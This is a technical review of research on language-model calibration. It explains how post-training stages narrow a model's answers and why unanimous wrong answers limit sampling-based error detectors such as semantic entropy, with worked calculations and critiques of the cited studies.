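Among base models that answered directly, calibration didn't improve with size or accuracy. Most models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model answers fewer questions correctly than a large one, but its answers are correspondingly more scattered. Calibration changed little when the models answered in full sentences, even though the worked examples varied in sentence structure so that the same answer would appear in many forms. This is good evidence that the match depends on the answers' meaning rather than their exact wording. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were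 better calibrated, but it used the probability of a single answer token.

The theory gives no reason to expect post-trained models to be calibrated. It doesn't predict overconfidence either, and the obvious candidate to explain that is reward training that favours the highest-scoring answer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated when it answered in sentences, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't, but the comparison covers only one family of models and one training recipe.

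Chain-of-thought reasoning made even base models poorly calibrated. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the votes. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right number and the other 20 scatter across different wrong answers, the semantic confidence is 60%, although the vote is right nearly every time on problems like this. Self-consistency voting works well here because it needs only a plurality, but anyone who reads the 60% as a probability will send many correct answers for checking. The same base models were calibrated when they had to state the number immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the cause. They solved fewer problems that way, and their most common answers had correspondingly smaller shares.

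In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version, Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by saying that a model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. They tested the explanation with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones fixed. They trained the LoRA version to answer a GSM8K question immediately with the answer the original model would eventually reach, right or wrong. They used 50 sampled answers per question for training and tested it on 2,000 held-out questions. They measured the gap between its predictions and the original model's answer distribution as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

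The test covered 15 combinations of five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles. Where the gap was small, the original model was well calibrated. Most of the combinations with a large gap and a large calibration error used chain-of-thought reasoning, so some other difference between reasoning and direct answers could account for much of the pattern. The half-billion-parameter model is stronger evidence of a link between the gap and calibration, because it also had a large gap and poor calibration when it answered in full sentences without chain of thought. A developer could run this test on new questions without knowing the right answers, but results from one model family and one dataset are weak grounds for relying on it.

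### Reasoning models

The theory doesn't cover reasoning models, because they are trained with RLVR, which doesn't use log loss, and because they usually can't predict their final answers before they start. These differences may affect confidence in opposite ways. Chains of thought made base models underconfident, while reward training tends to make models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues don't report reasoning models separately, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

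Other studies point towards overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The model's average confidence rose during training, and its measured overconfidence on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The test set has only 30 problems, and the model was already overconfident at the start. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also calls models trained with RLVR systematically overconfident, but it cites earlier studies for this and is itself about a confidence score that training can adjust directly. Neither paper establishes how often an answer with 70% of the votes is correct when the model uses long chains of reasoning. A developer who wants to treat the vote share as a probability has to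 check it against known answers for the particular model and type of problem.

### What an average leaves open

Calibration describes a model's answers to a set of questions as a whole. Suppose a base model has 98% semantic confidence in its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 98 right. It is perfectly calibrated on that set, yet on the other two questions it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Calibration is useful because it limits how common such errors are, but it can't identify them.

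An average can also hide differences between kinds of question. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions, half about capital cities and half about clockmakers. If it gets 90% of the capitals right and 50% of the clockmakers, it is calibrated over the whole set but underconfident about capitals and overconfident about clockmakers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on each of their four datasets separately, so the match doesn't come only from averaging trivia with mathematics. They extend the theory to cover this, on the condition that the model can easily recognize which dataset a question comes from. That condition is harder to meet when the groups are narrower or less obvious.

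The result also applies only to the most common answer. If 70% of the samples are Hull and 20% are York, calibrated semantic confidence doesn't imply that runners-up with a 20% share are right 20% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of the whole answer distribution too demanding to expect in general. Semantic entropy depends on that whole distribution, so its value doesn't translate into a probability of error in the same way, though it may still rank answers well by how doubtful they are.

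### Does fine-tuning or reward training do the damage?

In an older study, SFT harmed calibration more than reward training did. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on example instructions and replies, then applied RLHF. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data made it worse still. RLHF caused no significant additional harm, even after three passes.

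Zhu and colleagues measured something different from the Mistral comparison, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Their confidence score was the probability of the next token, such as the first token of a name or the letter of an option. They didn't sample whole answers and group them by meaning. Their RLHF experiment was also a mild test, because it used LoRA, which they had found to limit the harm from fine-tuning, and began with a model whose calibration SFT had already damaged. The result shows that RLHF needn't make calibration worse under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the same is true of the heavier reward training that commercial developers use.

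SFT may harm calibration even though it uses log loss, which should preserve calibration on a simple reading of the theory. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of datasets suggests why. Training on Alpaca, a collection of replies generated by a GPT model from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than training on the more varied conversations that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but its calibration then worsened. Repeated training on a small, uniform dataset can keep lowering the loss on that dataset while raising it elsewhere, and the theory predicts calibration only where the loss is near its minimum.

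*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests another possible cause. Fine-tuning on facts that a model already knew tended to make it overconfident, while fine-tuning on new facts improved its calibration. Presumably, further training on a familiar answer raises its probability without adding knowledge. Much of the data in a typical supervised fine-tuning set would be familiar to a strong base model.

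More recent comparisons confirm that post-training worsens calibration overall, but they are less clear about which stage is responsible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters. Given the same plain prompt, the base models had an average ECE of about 0.06 and the post-trained models 0.19. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the post-trained average to 0.22, so most of the increase comes from changes to the weights rather than the chat format. These models had gone through several kinds of post-training, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed one open model through SFT, DPO and RLVR and found more high-confidence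 errors after every stage. This suggests that all three contribute, but it is weak evidence because the paper's tables disagree about whether base or post-trained models are more accurate.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran the most direct comparison. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data with SFT, GRPO or DPO. They measured confidence by the probabilities of answer labels or, for open questions, by the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. The starting model had an average ECE of 0.163. SFT reduced it to 0.034, while GRPO left it at 0.135 and DPO at 0.117. SFT therefore removed most of the starting model's overconfidence, while more reward training removed little of it. The experiment doesn't show that reward training created the overconfidence, because the starting model had already been through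 reinforcement learning.

The difference affected a system Xie and colleagues built, which looked up documents only when the model's confidence in its answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the operator could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

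This experiment favored SFT because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, including the questions about whether an answer was correct. For mathematics and trivia, the data also used correct answers the model itself had produced. Zhu and colleagues had trained on general instructions and tested on different tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that SFT can repair calibration on the kinds of question it covers and damage it on others, which is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' requirement that training and test questions be alike. Reward training can damage calibration even on the questions used in training. If a model's best guess is right 60% of the time, the model earns the most reward for correct answers by giving that guess every time.

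## Why does post-training make a model's answers more alike?

Post-training narrows the range of text a model is likely to write. In *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, Yang and Holtzman (2025) measured this in Llama models with a "branching factor", the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities. It was about 12 for base models and about 1.2 for post-trained ones, so at most steps a single token has most of the probability in a post-trained model. Because the branching factor measures variety in tokens, a low value doesn't prove that the answers agree in meaning. For reward training, though, the narrowing of answers follows from simple arithmetic.

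### Paying only for right answers

Suppose a model faces 100 questions about obscure craftsmen that all look alike to it. For each, it has a first and a second candidate town. The first is right on 55 questions and the second on the other 45, and nothing the model has learned helps it tell which questions are which. If it gives the first candidate with probability *p*, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward per question is

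$$J(p) = 0.55\,p + 0.45\,(1-p) = 0.45 + 0.10\,p$$

This is a rising straight line, so its maximum is at *p* = 1. If the split were 99 to 1, the line would be steeper (0.01 + 0.98*p*), but it would still peak there. After complete training, the model gives its first candidate every time in both cases, so repeated sampling no longer shows which split was close to even.

The log loss used in pretraining is instead lowest at *p* = 0.55, so Nakkiran and colleagues expected base models, but not reward-trained ones, to give answers at rates that match the odds.

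*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* gives a general version of the argument. Expected accuracy is a linear function of the probabilities of all possible replies, so it has a maximum where a single reply has probability 1. The paper also claims that every optimum puts all the probability on one reply, which is true only if only one reply is correct. If several replies are correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward, so linearity alone doesn't explain why the mixture would narrow.

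Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation in the course of training. A model learns from the replies it samples, so a likelier reply gets more reinforcement. In their simplified model, the odds between two outcomes *i* and *j* change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the advantage *a* is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two equally correct solutions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and errors take up the other 0.5. Both solutions have an advantage of 0.5, but the first gets a push of 0.15 and the second only 0.10, so the first pulls ahead. In a small grid world with four equally good end points, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them.

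Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable and say that the odds grow exponentially, but exponential growth overstates the speed for equally good answers. Once errors make up only 1% of the replies, a correct reply has an advantage of 0.01, so training barely reinforces it.

### Keeping the model close to where it started

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reward training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, multiplied by a coefficient *β*. Training then maximizes

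$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires *r*(*y*) − *β* ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this established result to work out what perfect training would produce. In the clockmaker question, a reference model might give Hull 50%, York 30% and Leeds 20%. If Hull gets a reward of 1, the other answers get 0, and *β* is 0.25, the reward multiplies Hull's weight by *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 54.6.

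| Answer | Probability before | Weight after reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.50 | 27.3 | 0.982 |
| York | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Leeds | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

Here the model has learned the right answer to one question, so its new confidence is justified. The 100 lookalike questions are harder because the model can't tell them apart and has to use one distribution for all of them. Across these questions, the two candidate answers earn average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. The next table shows the first candidate's share after training with different penalties, starting from a model whose odds were correct.

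| *β* | First candidate right on 55 of 100 | First candidate right on 99 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 99.98% |
| 0.05 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

With a strong penalty, the model's repeated answers still disagree, but they understate its uncertainty. With a weak penalty, the uncertainty remains only in the exact probabilities, which users of a chat assistant never see. For example, if the model gives one answer a probability of 99.5%, ten samples will all give that answer about 95% of the time.

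GX-Chen and colleagues describe a *β* of 0.001 as common, and at that setting a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by more than 10<sup>43</sup>. Some developers leave the penalty out entirely, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, dropped it from their experiments because doing so had become common practice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already argued that reward maximization is a flawed objective for language models because it makes the distribution collapse.

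### Wrong answers earn the same whether or not they agree

In the clockmaker example, the ratio of York to Leeds is 3 to 2 both before and after training. GX-Chen and colleagues show that training preserves the ratio between any two answers with the same reward, whatever the size of the penalty. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, the spread of the wrong answers therefore doesn't affect a model's average reward. If two models are each right half the time, but one always answers York when it is wrong and the other names ten different towns, both get an average reward of 0.5, even though the second model's errors are much easier to catch.

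Consistent errors arise because the model applies what it learned from one question to others that look the same. Training raises the first candidate's share on all 100 lookalike questions, including the 45 on which it is wrong. Reward training doesn't concentrate the wrong answers to a single question on one of them. In the equation from Sinha and colleagues, wrong answers have negative advantages, so the most common one loses probability fastest and the rest become slightly more even.

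GRPO also does little to correct an error the model already makes consistently. It scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If all eight attempts wrongly answer York, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Typical text and self-made labels

Preference training also narrows a model's answers because the people who compare replies systematically favor familiar text, as research in cognitive psychology would predict. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias. They confirmed it in preference datasets and consider it a central cause of the loss of variety.

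The KL formula shows how a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose that, besides judging quality, annotators give each reply a bonus of *α* ln *p*<sub>ref</sub>, which is higher for likelier text. For replies of equal quality, the optimum becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, the exponent is 3, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Sampling from the reference distribution at a temperature of one third would give the same probabilities, but training builds the change into the weights. If the most likely answer is a popular misconception and the annotators don't know it is false, the misconception gets the bonus.

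*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the bias appears even between equally correct replies. A reward model that predicted the annotators' preferences perfectly would therefore reproduce the bias, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it. The same paper cautions that collapse isn't universal, since some models give more varied output than the texts they are meant to match.

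When they have no answer key, some developers train a model on its own majority vote. The model answers a question several times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and answers that match it are rewarded. Self-consistency is usually a way to measure agreement, but training on it increases agreement, even when the majority is wrong. If 60% of the answers are York and the correct answer is Hull, training rewards York and its share grows.

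In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems, using three Qwen3 models. With this method, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. Before the fall, the majority labels had become steadily less accurate, so the model was increasingly learning from its own mistakes. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out questions with wrong labels. This is good evidence that reinforcing errors caused the collapse, but the fix requires an answer key.

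*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that the easiest way to make a model's replies agree is to raise the probability of one final answer directly, without improving the reasoning that leads to it.

### Three training routes for one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tracked the loss of variety through each stage of Olmo 3's post-training. Olmo 3 suits this because its developers released the intermediate versions and the training data. The developers trained three lines of models from one base model with 7 billion parameters: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which goes straight to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

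The study covered 15 tasks, from mathematics and programming to summaries and stories, with 16 replies to each prompt. A separate model turned each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, and the study measured variety as the average distance between the vectors. For the Think models, the measurement included only the text after the reasoning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

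| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT caused nearly all of the loss of variety in answers. Its worked examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT uses log loss, which trains the student to give each answer as often as it appears in the training data, and here the teachers set those frequencies. If both teachers always give the same answer, a student that fits the data perfectly will always give it too, even if nothing else it learned supports that answer.

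The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and trained on examples from more sources. It regained a median of 40% of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of what it had regained. The recovery suggests that broader data helps. However, the new examples also left out the reasoning, and any retraining might restore some variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

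RL-Zero's 93% is only limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these runs had less effect on the model in general. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got 50–61% of problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A longer run on programming is better evidence that reinforcement learning needn't narrow the output. It raised the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt from 2% to 67% without reducing the average distance between replies. In the Instruct line, by contrast, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

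Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the long reasoning makes the answers more alike. They made the Think models skip it by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. On GSM8K, variety stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the base model. Accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. On TruthfulQA, variety rose only from 0.075 to 0.089, compared with 0.353 for the base model.

The paper concludes that the collapse is in the weights and that suppressing the reasoning never restores variety. This holds for questions with a definite answer, which matter most for detecting errors. But on summaries of Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning doubled variety from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, although the summaries got worse.

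Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. To estimate how much, the study compared the variety among all replies with the variety among correct replies. On IFEval, which tests whether a reply obeys instructions about its format, 83% of the loss remained when only correct replies were counted, so post-training had mostly narrowed the range of correct replies. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on the MBPP programming problems and under 10% on HumanEval, where the base model's variety had consisted mostly of programs that didn't work.

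This split is more useful for studying creativity than uncertainty. If a question has one right answer, making the correct replies more alike does no harm. Detection depends on whether the remaining wrong replies still differ from one another, which the study didn't measure separately. Its distance measure would also miss some of the difference, since two solutions with the same working but different final numbers can score as very similar.

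### Confidence during reinforcement learning

Direct measurements of confidence under RLVR fit the derivation, with some qualifications. In the GRPO run in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The smaller variance may matter more than the higher average for finding errors, because rescaling does little to separate scores that barely differ.

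Yaldiz and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice questions and to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. These are the smallest model's results on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5% | 0.30 |
| After SFT | 68.6% | 0.07 |
| After GRPO | 73.7% | 0.24 |

GRPO appears to improve calibration, but only because accuracy rose. Average confidence was about 97% before GRPO and about 98% after, so GRPO neither caused the overconfidence nor removed it. The starting models had already been through Qwen's own post-training. Confidence here is the probability of the answer's letter after the reasoning is written. It can be close to 100% in every reasoning chain even if different chains end in different letters, so the result is weak evidence about disagreement between samples.

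The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also matters. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, first in simulated data and then in experiments on cells. Models trained with GRPO gave the highest probability allowed whenever the true probability was above 50%, and the lowest whenever it was below. Their ECE on the simulated data was 0.24, compared with under 0.01 for models trained with PPO or RLOO.

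GRPO was as well calibrated as PPO and RLOO once the experimenters stopped dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Some of the overconfidence blamed on RLVR may therefore come from this step in GRPO. But these models were rewarded for their predicted probabilities, so their good calibration doesn't imply that PPO or RLOO would preserve the odds when models are rewarded only for being right.

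### What the narrowing buys, and what it costs

The narrowing helps a user who asks only once. On the 100 lookalike questions, a model that samples its two candidate answers at their true odds is right 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time, while a model that always gives the more likely one is right 55% of the time. In the Olmo 3 study, the base model got 56% of the GSM8K problems right with one reply and 80% with a majority vote over 16. The Think model got 93% right with one reply, and voting added only 0.4 points.

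For short answers, a developer could get the same benefit without changing the distribution by sampling from the calibrated model at a low temperature. This would return the most likely answer and keep the model's probabilities available to anyone who wanted them. It works less well for long reasoning, where finding the most frequent final answer takes many samples, so training saves computation there.

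The defense also applies only when narrowing makes answers more accurate, and some narrowing doesn't. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its accuracy with one attempt on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model was solving 64% of its training problems on at least seven of eight attempts, so most of the training was making known solutions more likely. Stopping earlier would have kept more variety with almost no loss of accuracy.

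Post-training can also narrow a model's answers when no answer is better than another. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and calculated the exact probability of each reply. In all 15 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned version was further from an even spread. For Gemma-3-4b, choosing from 1 to 30, the distance from an even spread rose from 0.135 to 0.966, out of a maximum of 0.967. When the experiment supplied the opening "Answer: ", the tuned model gave 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar pattern on prompts that call for an even choice, with over 94% of calls returning the same option. A model that always says 17 is no more accurate than one that varies, and its consistency doesn't reflect any knowledge.

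Before reward training, the model's answers to each of the 100 lookalike questions split 55/45, so ten samples almost never all agree, and a check for disagreement would flag nearly all the questions as doubtful. After training with a *β* of 0.02, single replies are right on about 55 questions instead of about 50, but all ten samples now agree on roughly 95 of the 100. The unanimous answer is wrong on about 43 of those, and the check would miss them.

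## How often do aligned models repeat the same wrong answer, and what do the detectors then miss?

Researchers measure how often real models behave like the one in the craftsmen example by sampling several answers to each question in a test. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions on which all the answers have the same meaning, whether they are right or wrong. A high rate may therefore only mean that the model knows a lot.

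Liu measured most extensively how often aligned models repeat the same answer. The post-trained version of Qwen3-14B, an open model, answered 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 1, with replies cut off after 40 tokens. A program that compared the text of the replies put all ten answers in one group on 40% of the questions. When it compared embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent a text's meaning, it did so on 79%.

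Liu then used the text comparison on the first 200 questions to compare base models with post-trained ones.

| Model | Single-cluster rate | Average number of groups in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
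| Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT (Tulu-3) | 0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tulu-3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Post-training made a large difference to Qwen and a small one to the other models. Zephyr's rates of 1.5% and 4.0% correspond to three and eight questions out of 200, and Tulu-3's 0.5% is a single question. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT doesn't. The last column gives little support for this. SFT and DPO each removed about 0.6 groups in the Zephyr models, while in the Tulu-3 models SFT removed about 0.4 groups and the later stages restored most of them.

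The Olmo 3 study found that SFT caused most of the narrowing in one line of models, while DPO caused much of it in another. Which stage narrows the answers most therefore seems to depend on the developer's data and settings. Qwen3 showed the largest effect, but its developers haven't released a version that stops after SFT, so nobody outside the company can run the same comparison on it.

### The rate depends on what counts as the same answer

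Liu's text comparison looks at pairs of adjacent characters. It groups two replies if they share at least 40% of the distinct pairs found across both. On the clockmaker question, "He came from Hull" and "He came from York" share 11 of 19 pairs (58%), so they wrongly count as the same answer. "Hull" and "He came from Hull" share only 3 of 15 (20%), so they wrongly count as different. Liu calls this the most conservative measure because it gives lower rates than embeddings, but it can still merge contradictory answers.

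Two-way entailment, the usual way to group answers for semantic entropy, put all the answers to a question in one cluster for 6–9% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the text comparison. Entailment probably splits too much, since it separates two replies if one adds a detail. The true rate could be well above 9%, but these methods don't determine it.

The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct are even further apart. Its rate was 1.0% by text comparison, but on 50 of the same questions it was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. Liu treats the 92% as confirmation. But the correlation between the two embedding models' group counts was only 0.03, so they hardly agreed on which questions were the exceptions. At least one of them probably measures something other than whether the answers agree, such as whether the replies share a topic.

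The rate also depends on the threshold for text overlap. Raising the threshold from 20% to 60% lowered Qwen's rate from 59% to 29%. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the rate rises as the threshold gets stricter, which is impossible because a stricter threshold can only split groups. The exact percentages therefore need some caution.

The 40-token limit also raises the rate. In a test on 50 questions, allowing 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%. Some of that drop is an artefact, since longer replies have more room to differ in wording. Of the 16 questions with unanimous short answers, five had unanimous answers at every length.

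The 27.5-point difference between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen is more reliable than either rate alone, because Liu measured both in the same way. But post-trained models tend to phrase their replies in a uniform style, and comparing characters can't distinguish uniform wording from uniform content. The difference is therefore good evidence that Qwen's post-training made its replies more alike, and weaker evidence of how often the model settled on one answer.

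### What unanimous answers cost a detector

Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on single-cluster questions, which is true by definition. Every such question has an entropy of 0, so each comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win.

The effect on a whole test takes a short calculation. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. On 400 of the questions its samples all agree, and 30% of those 400 unanimous answers are wrong. Suppose also that semantic entropy works perfectly on the other 600, so that every wrong answer there has a higher entropy than every right one. The AUROC compares each wrong answer with each right one, and there are three kinds of pair:

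| Wrong answer | Right answer | How often | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Varied or unanimous | 60% | 1 |
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 40% × 40% = 16% | 0.5 |
| Unanimous | Varied | 40% × 60% = 24% | 0 |

The total is 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68. No improvement in how the detector handles varied answers can raise it further. In general, if *a* is the share of wrong answers that are unanimous and *b* is the share of right answers that are unanimous, the ceiling is

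$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - a + \frac{ab}{2}$$

The ceiling depends mostly on *a*. Keep the 300 errors and the 400 unanimous questions, and change only how many of the unanimous answers are wrong:

| Unanimous answers that are wrong | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 |
| 15% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.43 |

In the last row, agreement is a warning sign, because half the unanimous answers are wrong, compared with only 100 of the other 600. The single-cluster rate is 40% in every row, so you can't tell from that rate alone whether a detector will work. Liu advises against sampling-based methods when more than 5% of questions are single-cluster. That rule would exclude these methods even for the model in the first row, whose unanimous answers are right 95% of the time.

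In Liu's results, semantic entropy based on the text comparison had an AUROC of 0.548 over all 790 questions and 0.572 on the questions whose answers fell into more than one group. About 45% of the model's answers were wrong. By the same arithmetic, about 43% of the unanimous answers must have been wrong, so agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

Semantic entropy was nearly as uninformative when the answers varied. Its AUROC on those questions was only 0.572, compared with 0.548 on all questions.

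The entailment results support this reading. Only 6–9% of questions got unanimous answers, so the ceiling is above 0.9, but semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.51. If the method found about five different groups per question, the main reason can't be the one Liu gives, that the model's answers are too uniform for any grouping method to help. Either the groups reflected wording more than meaning, or the variation in meaning had little to do with whether the answer was right.

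With 200 questions, the margin of error is also wide, from about 0.42 to 0.59. A later run with Mistral-7B-Instruct and longer replies scored higher, with 0.639 using entailment and 0.625 using the text comparison. Token entropy, which needs only one answer, scored 0.599 on the full test.

### Consistent errors become a larger share as models grow

The ceiling formula depends most on the share of errors that are unanimous, and Tan and colleagues studied those errors directly. They tested nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the answer changes between samples, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

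The two kinds of error may have different causes, which would explain this pattern. A larger model remembers more facts, so it guesses less often, but if its training text repeats a false claim, it can learn that claim as well as a true one. Tan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes. All nine models were post-trained, so the study can't show how many of the consistent errors existed before post-training.

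They also compared detectors on each kind of error, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent errors. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.91–0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.44–0.52 for consistent ones. The low score for consistent errors again nearly follows from the definition, because a consistent error has an entropy of about 0, while some right answers vary a little and so can look more doubtful than the wrong ones. Detectors that don't rely on sampling also did worse on consistent errors, which the definition doesn't explain.

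These figures show how a detector can appear to get worse as a model improves. Suppose a small model makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions, 80 of them consistent, and a larger model makes 200, again with 80 consistent. Take 0.91 as the AUROC for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for consistent ones. The overall AUROC is their average, weighted by the number of errors of each kind:

$$0.8 \times 0.91 + 0.2 \times 0.45 \approx 0.82 \qquad\quad 0.6 \times 0.91 + 0.4 \times 0.45 \approx 0.73$$

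In this example, the check misses the same 80 errors with either model, so the larger model isn't more dangerous. But the check is less useful on the larger model, because it can catch only 120 errors instead of 320, while the sampling takes at least as much compute.

### Why common misconceptions are the hardest case

Most of the evidence that semantic entropy fails comes from TruthfulQA, which isn't a typical test because its questions target popular misconceptions. When a model guesses at a fact it doesn't know, its answers can vary from sample to sample. But a popular misconception is one particular wrong answer that may appear thousands of times in the training text, so a model that has learned this text well will put most of its probability on that answer.

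In one of Liu's examples, the model was asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and in all ten replies it correctly said that they pass through the body harmlessly. In another, it was asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride. It gave the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", in some replies and the more historical "The Regulars are coming out" in others, probably because the training text contained both. If the text had contained only the misquotation, all ten replies would probably have been identical and wrong.

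Semantic entropy also performs poorly on these questions for models without modern post-training. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and 0.55 for Mistral-7B, both instruction-tuned. It reports 0.56 and 0.60 for two sizes of GPT-2, a base model from 2019 with no instruction or preference training. GPT-2 is much smaller and weaker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Still, a score below 0.6 on TruthfulQA doesn't prove that alignment training weakened semantic entropy.

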